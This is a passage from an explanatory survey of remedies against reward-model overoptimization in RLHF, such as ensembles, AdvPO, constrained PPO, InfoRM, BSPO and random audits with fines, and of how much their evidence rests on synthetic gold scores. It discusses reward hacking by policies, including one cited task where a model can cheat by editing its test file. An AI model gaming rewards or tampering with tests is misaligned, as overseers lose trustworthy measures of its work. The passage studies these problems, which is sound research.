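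| Measure at the end of training | Single proxy (3 runs) | Minimum of two proxies (2 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gold score | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| Share of proxy gain not matched by gold | 41% | 22% |
| Win rate against the initial policy, independent judges | 66.6% | 61.4% |
| Average answer length | 424 tokens | 728 tokens |

The ensemble improved both gold-based measures, nearly halving the unmatched share of the proxy gain and slightly raising the gold score. By the judges' measure, it did worse than a single proxy. The two ensemble runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, but that spread still puts both below the single-proxy average. These results come from only one policy and one pair of proxies.

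Wang and colleagues did not investigate why the ensemble did worse. The Llama proxy may be the cause, since their main reinforcement-learning runs used proxies from only the Qwen and Llama families. A Qwen policy trained on the Llama proxy alone also wrote very long answers and left most factual questions unanswered. With the minimum rule, the reward is the lower of the two proxies' scores, so a direct answer that the Llama proxy underrates would lose to other answers, as answer D did in the example.

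## Which other remedies rest mainly on synthetic gold scores?

Nearly all the other remedies rest mainly on synthetic gold scores. Besides ensembles, researchers have tried penalizing uncertain rewards, capping the reward, changing how the proxy learns, and keeping the policy near the proxy's training data. In each case, the main evidence that the remedy stops overoptimization is that the gold score does not fall. Two teams also had outside judges compare responses, but those responses came from other policies, which the teams had trained with human labels. In an October 2026 study, independent judges compared the same policies that the gold model scored, and their judgments sometimes differed from the gold scores.

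### Penalizing uncertain rewards from one proxy

An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much several proxies disagree, which means keeping them all in memory. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from a single proxy. The last step of a reward model multiplies an embedding e (the list of numbers with which the network represents a prompt and response) by a list of learned weights φ. Those weights depend heavily on the preference data. If few training responses have embeddings that point in a certain direction, the data say little about the weight for that direction. The team adds up the training embeddings in a matrix M = λI + Σeeᵀ, where λ is a small constant and I the identity matrix, and defines the uncertainty of a new response as

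$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}$$

where b sets how wide a margin of error to allow. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with embedding (1, 0) resembles much of the training data and has an uncertainty of 0.1b. A response with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 0.5b.

The obvious remedy is to subtract U from each response's score. The team's own method, AdvPO, instead looks for the weights within the margin of error that are least favorable to the policy as a whole, and trains the policy against those:

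$$\max_\pi \min_{\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_M \le b} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi^\top e(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[\phi^\top e(x,y_{\text{ref}})] - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

Here φ̂ is the weights the proxy learned, and y_ref is a reference response, such as one that people preferred. The inner step has an exact solution. If g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the references, the least favorable weights reduce the policy's reward advantage over the references by b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

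This penalty is never larger than the average of the penalties for single responses, measured from the same references. Suppose half the policy's responses have the embedding (0, 1), the other half have (0, −1), and the references' embeddings average to zero. Penalizing each response separately subtracts 0.5b on average, but AdvPO subtracts nothing, because an error in the second weight raises the predicted reward of one half by as much as it lowers that of the other.

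Both penalties rely on the embedding to separate good responses from bad ones. If the proxy represents an invented fact in much the same way as a real one, the invented fact looks familiar and gets a low uncertainty estimate.

In the synthetic test, PPO without a KL penalty overoptimized, while AdvPO kept the gold score high. AdvPO also kept the policy's KL divergence small, so stopping early might have given some of the same benefit. AdvPO's uncertainty estimate rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. On Reddit summaries, an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter proxies tracked this gap less well, and using five did not help.

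Zhang and colleagues then repeated the training with proxies trained on human labels. GPT-4 compared the responses in both orders, and three people voted when its verdicts conflicted or the result was a tie. On 200 dialogue prompts, AdvPO won 31% of comparisons against PPO and lost 20%, and on 100 summaries it won 75% and lost 18%. Part of the gain came from the reference responses. Against a version of PPO that also used them, AdvPO won 55% of the summary comparisons and lost 39%, a lead that could be due to chance with so few prompts.

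*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) keeps the single-model approach and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on four public preference datasets to output an uncertainty along with each reward.

### Capping each reward

Moskovitz and colleagues proposed constrained PPO in 2023 for rewards with several components, such as one for relevance and one for style. They assume that each component tracks quality only up to some value, and they keep the policy from pushing it further. In a simple form, the policy maximizes the sum of the components r_i, minus the usual KL penalty, while the average of each component stays at or below a cap θ_i. Training enforces the caps through a multiplier μ_i for each component, which turns the reward into

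$$\sum_i (1-\mu_i)\, r_i(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

Each μ_i starts at zero and grows while the average of r_i is above its cap. At μ_i = 1, r_i no longer affects the policy's reward, and above 1, raising r_i lowers that reward.

Juntao Dai and colleagues retested the method with a single proxy in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. The cap held the proxy score near its limit, but the gold score kept changing, which is possible because many different policies have the same average proxy score. The multipliers also made training less stable.

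Setting the caps also requires an experiment to find where quality stops improving. In a synthetic setup, the gold model can measure this. A developer would instead need human judgments at several checkpoints, with roughly 2,400 comparisons at each for the precision discussed earlier.

### Changing how the proxy learns

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, start from the idea that proxies pick up details of the training responses that have nothing to do with preference. Their proxy first compresses each response into a short list of random numbers s, drawn from normal distributions whose means and spreads the network chooses, and then computes the reward from s alone. The training loss charges for the information in s:

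$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) + \gamma\big[\text{KL}(p(s \mid y_w)\,\|\,N) + \text{KL}(p(s \mid y_l)\,\|\,N)\big]$$

N is a fixed standard normal distribution, and γ is the weight on the information penalty. Before weighting, the penalty for a number with mean m and standard deviation v is ½(m² + v² − 1 − log v²) nats. Pure noise, with m = 0 and v = 1, has no penalty. A number that records some feature precisely, say with m = 1 and v = 0.1, has a penalty of 2.3 nats, so the network keeps it only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh the weighted penalty.

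The synthetic test used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, and proxies built from Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the largest proxy, the gold score under InfoRM kept rising whether or not 25% of the labels were flipped, while the policy badly overoptimized an ordinary proxy trained on flipped labels. This fits InfoRM's design, because memorizing which pairs have wrong labels takes a lot of information, which the loss penalizes.

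InfoRM's information penalty does not remove a bias that the labels reward. If the gold model prefers lists, then knowing whether a response is a list helps predict the label, so the reward model keeps that information despite the penalty. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found this weakness in a different experiment. It trained policies against InfoRM and two other robust reward models, and an unwanted bias became more common with all three because they scored biased responses higher.

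WARM (2024), one of the other two, trains several reward models from the same starting model with different training settings and averages their parameters. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single model. The bias grew much faster with WARM than with the others.

Miao and colleagues also compared InfoRM with WARM on policies trained with human labels, using GPT-4 as the judge. InfoRM won 63% of comparisons and lost 18% on Reddit summaries, but won 30% and lost 29% on AlpacaFarm instructions. Each method ran with its best learning rate and KL penalty. If GPT-4's verdicts helped pick those settings, the final comparison is not a fully independent test.

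The compressed numbers can also show overoptimization without a gold model. The team groups the optimized policy's responses into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest response of the initial policy, and adds up the distances, weighted by cluster size, to get an index. If 90 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.1 and the other 10 form one at a distance of 8, the index is 89, and 80 of that comes from the 10 outliers. In one run with an ordinary proxy, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a statistical distance in the same space and finds that reward-hacked responses lie far from normal ones. In both cases GPT-4 decided which responses counted as overoptimized, so the index's link to overoptimization depends on GPT-4's judgment.

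*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) changes reward model training in a different way. It samples several responses from the policy, picks the one that the reward model scores highest, and trains the reward model to give those responses lower scores while still predicting the preference labels. A response can then keep a high score only if the labels support it.

### Keeping the policy where the proxy has data

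Dai and colleagues treat overoptimization as a problem of unfamiliar text. Their proxy has a second output that predicts the next token of the responses in the preference data. A token counts as supported if its predicted probability is above a small cutoff.

PPO normally trains a helper network, the critic, to predict how much reward a partly written response will earn. It then reinforces tokens that do better than predicted. In Dai and colleagues' method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), the critic's target drops to a fixed minimum whenever the latest token is unsupported:

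$$V(\text{text up to token } a_t) \leftarrow \begin{cases} \text{usual target} & \text{if } \beta(a_t \mid \text{earlier text}) > \varepsilon \\ V_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here β is the predicted probability and ε is the cutoff. PPO therefore makes unsupported tokens rarer, while supported tokens keep their usual values. An ordinary KL penalty instead penalizes any move away from the initial policy, even toward text well covered by the proxy's training data.

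The team tested the premise by comparing responses written during training with the initial policy's answers. When the responses contained only supported tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs. When they contained unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance. However, the test treats the gold model's preferences as correct, and the gold model may also be unreliable on strange text.

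BSPO's gold score rose throughout training and ended above those of five baselines: PPO with and without a KL penalty, constrained PPO and two kinds of ensemble. The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, a 7-billion-parameter policy and three proxy sizes from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The team also proved that the method improves steadily toward the supported policy with the highest proxy score.

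BSPO does not address errors on familiar text, such as the drift toward lists that Eisenstein and colleagues saw in their dialogue experiment. Some of the labeled responses there were lists, so every token in a list could be supported, and in that case BSPO would not stop the drift. Dai and colleagues note that the method assumes a well-trained proxy, and that a prompt unlike those in the preference data may have no supported response.

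### Auditing some of the training samples

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tried a remedy that brings the gold model into training. Each response has a probability p of an audit. An unaudited response earns its proxy score z_p. An audited one earns its gold score z_g, minus a fine if the proxy overrated it by more than a tolerance τ:

$$R = z_g - F\cdot\max(0,\; z_p - z_g - \tau)$$

F is the penalty for each point by which the proxy–gold difference exceeds a tolerance. The tolerance is the 90th percentile of that difference on the initial policy's answers, so about one in ten of those answers exceeds it.

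In a classic economic model of crime, only the expected punishment matters, so a rare large fine deters as well as a frequent small one. To test this, the team held p × F at 1. Take an invented response with a proxy score of 2.5 and a gold score of 1.0, and let τ be 0.5, which makes the excess 1:

| Audit probability | Fine per point | Reward if audited | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
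| 2% | 50 | −49 | 1.47 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 20 | −19 | 1.43 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 5 | −4 | 1.20 | 2.6 |

The expected fine is 1 in every row, but more frequent audits also replace the proxy score with the gold score more often and make the reward much less erratic.

The team ran the audits on the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy. Two judges from the Gemma family compared each final policy with the initial one:

| Condition | Win rate, judges | Average gold score | Share of proxy gain not matched by gold |
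|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 66.6% | 1.67 | 41% |
| 2% audited, fine 50 | 67.2% | 1.72 | 20% |
| 5% audited, fine 20 | 70.9% | 1.71 | 21% |
| 20% audited, fine 5 | 71.4% | 1.90 | 11% |
| 5% audited, no fine | 68.0% | 1.73 | 37% |
| Audits when two proxies disagree, fine 20 | 73.1% | 1.67 | 5% |
| Every response scored by gold | 75.7% | 2.24 | −26% |
| Length penalty, no audits | 60.4% | 1.27 | 60% |

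With the expected fine held equal, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the rise came between 2% and 5%, and the win rates at 5% and 20% were almost the same, so the gain may level off above 5% instead of following a straight line. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to noise, because a few heavily fined samples dominated each update when audits were rare.

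At a 5% audit rate, replacing the proxy score raised the win rate by 1.4 points without a fine and 4.3 points with one, which suggests that most of the gain came from the fine. Per thousand audits, auditing at random at that rate and auditing when the proxies disagreed gave nearly the same improvement.

The length penalty did worse than no remedy, both on the gold score and with the judges. The team chose its strength in 150-step pilot runs, where answers stayed close to their original length of 240 tokens, but by step 600 the average answer had shrunk to 152 tokens. A penalty adjusted during training might do better, but length was not the main problem. In the runs without a remedy, growing length was associated with only about 22% of the proxy gain that had no matching gain in gold score.

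The 2% row shows why the team switched to independent judges. These audits halved the unmatched share, from 41% to 20%, but raised the win rate by only 0.6 points. The fine depends on the difference between proxy and gold scores, and the unmatched share is calculated from that same difference, so training pushes it down directly. A policy can reduce the difference by writing answers with lower proxy scores, without writing better ones. The average gold score has a similar problem, because audited responses are rewarded with their gold scores, including for whatever the gold model overrates.

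Even with the judges, the gold model still had some influence, because the team had already used gold scores to choose the size of the fine. Of the values the team tried, only an expected fine of 1 closed between a quarter and three quarters of the gap to full gold reward.

### How many of the claims rest on the gold score alone

| Remedy | Gold model | Labels for the proxy | Proxy; policy | Result on the gold score | Outside check |
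|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPO | 13B | Bradley–Terry samples, 30% mislabeled | 7B; 7B | Stays high where PPO falls | GPT-4 and people, on other policies trained with human labels |
| Constrained PPO, as retested | 8B | Gold verdicts | 0.8B to 2.7B; 7B | Keeps changing although the proxy score stays at its cap | None in the main retest |
| InfoRM | 7B | Gold verdicts, with or without 25% flipped | 70M to 1.4B; 1.4B | Keeps rising where an ordinary proxy's falls | GPT-4, on other policies trained with human labels |
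| BSPO | 8B | Gold verdicts | 0.8B to 2.7B; 7B | Highest of six methods | A supplementary test in which a language model imitates people |
| Random audits with fines | Two of 8B, averaged | Gold verdicts, near-ties dropped | 1.7B; 1.7B | 0.04 to 0.23 above no audits | Two Gemma judges, on the same policies |
| Length penalty | Same | Same | Same | 0.40 below no remedy | Two Gemma judges, on the same policies |

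The main synthetic results for four of the six remedies rest on the gold score alone. None of the four studies behind the table had people compare policies trained in the synthetic setup. Separate tests with human labels make it more likely that AdvPO and InfoRM are useful, but they do not confirm the shape of the gold curves, and people judged only some of the AdvPO comparisons. WARM has no row in the table because Miao and colleagues compared it only in their tests with human labels.

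The size of the benefit is also hard to compare across AdvPO, InfoRM and BSPO, because their studies present the synthetic results mainly as plots, each on the scale of a different gold model.

### When the remedy is fitted to the evaluator

Tuning a remedy's settings (such as the margin b, the coefficient γ or the cutoff ε) on gold scores gives it an unfair advantage over an untuned baseline. Suppose ten settings produce equally good policies, but the gold model's quirks make their gold scores differ with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the ten will on average score 0.08 above the mean.

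*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* tunes the weights of its mixture of models on a small sample of gold scores. This is sensible if the gold reward is what the developer wants. But when a learned gold model supplies the scores for both tuning and final evaluation, the result partly measures how well the weights fit that model.

The problem is smaller when the gold reward is exact. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a task in which a model writes code to solve an arithmetic problem and can cheat by editing the file that tests it. The gold reward runs the solution against the original tests. The remedy adds a learned reward for resembling human demonstrations, although 10% of those demonstrations cheat. The resulting model nearly matched one trained directly on the gold reward and rarely cheated. Tuning a method on this score could not exploit an evaluator's preferences, because the tests don't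 depend on any, but most chatbot requests have no such tests.

Supporters of the synthetic setup can reply that a common test can be useful even if it misjudges quality. Dai and colleagues trained all six methods on the same proxy and scored them with the same gold model. If the gold model overrates every method's answers by the same amount, the error cancels in the differences between their scores. Gold-model scoring also costs less than human judging, so a team can include more baselines and seeds.

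The cancellation fails if remedies move the policy toward different kinds of text, as they are designed to do. A length penalty produces short answers, an ensemble may produce long ones, and a gold model's error can differ between the two. As a rough check, ranking Wang and colleagues' nine conditions (the eight in the table above and an ensemble) by average gold score and by the judges' win rate gives a Spearman correlation of only about 0.48. This is a harsh test because the gold score was part of the training reward in six of the nine. Among the other three, the length penalty ranked worst by both measures, but the ensemble ranked above using no remedy by only one of them. In AlpacaFarm, simulated and human rankings agreed much more closely, with a correlation of 0.98 (0.94 without outside models such as GPT-4), but that test covered general training methods, not remedies against overoptimization.

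The reply would be stronger if rankings stayed the same when the same final policies were scored by a second gold model from another family, trained on different data. Researchers would also have to tune the baselines as thoroughly as the new method and choose every setting using held-out preference labels instead of gold scores. Rescoring takes little compute because it needs no new training. A human check of the final ranking is also affordable, since comparing a new method with five baselines on 500 prompts each would take 2,500 judgments, or about $750 at AlpacaFarm's crowdworker price.
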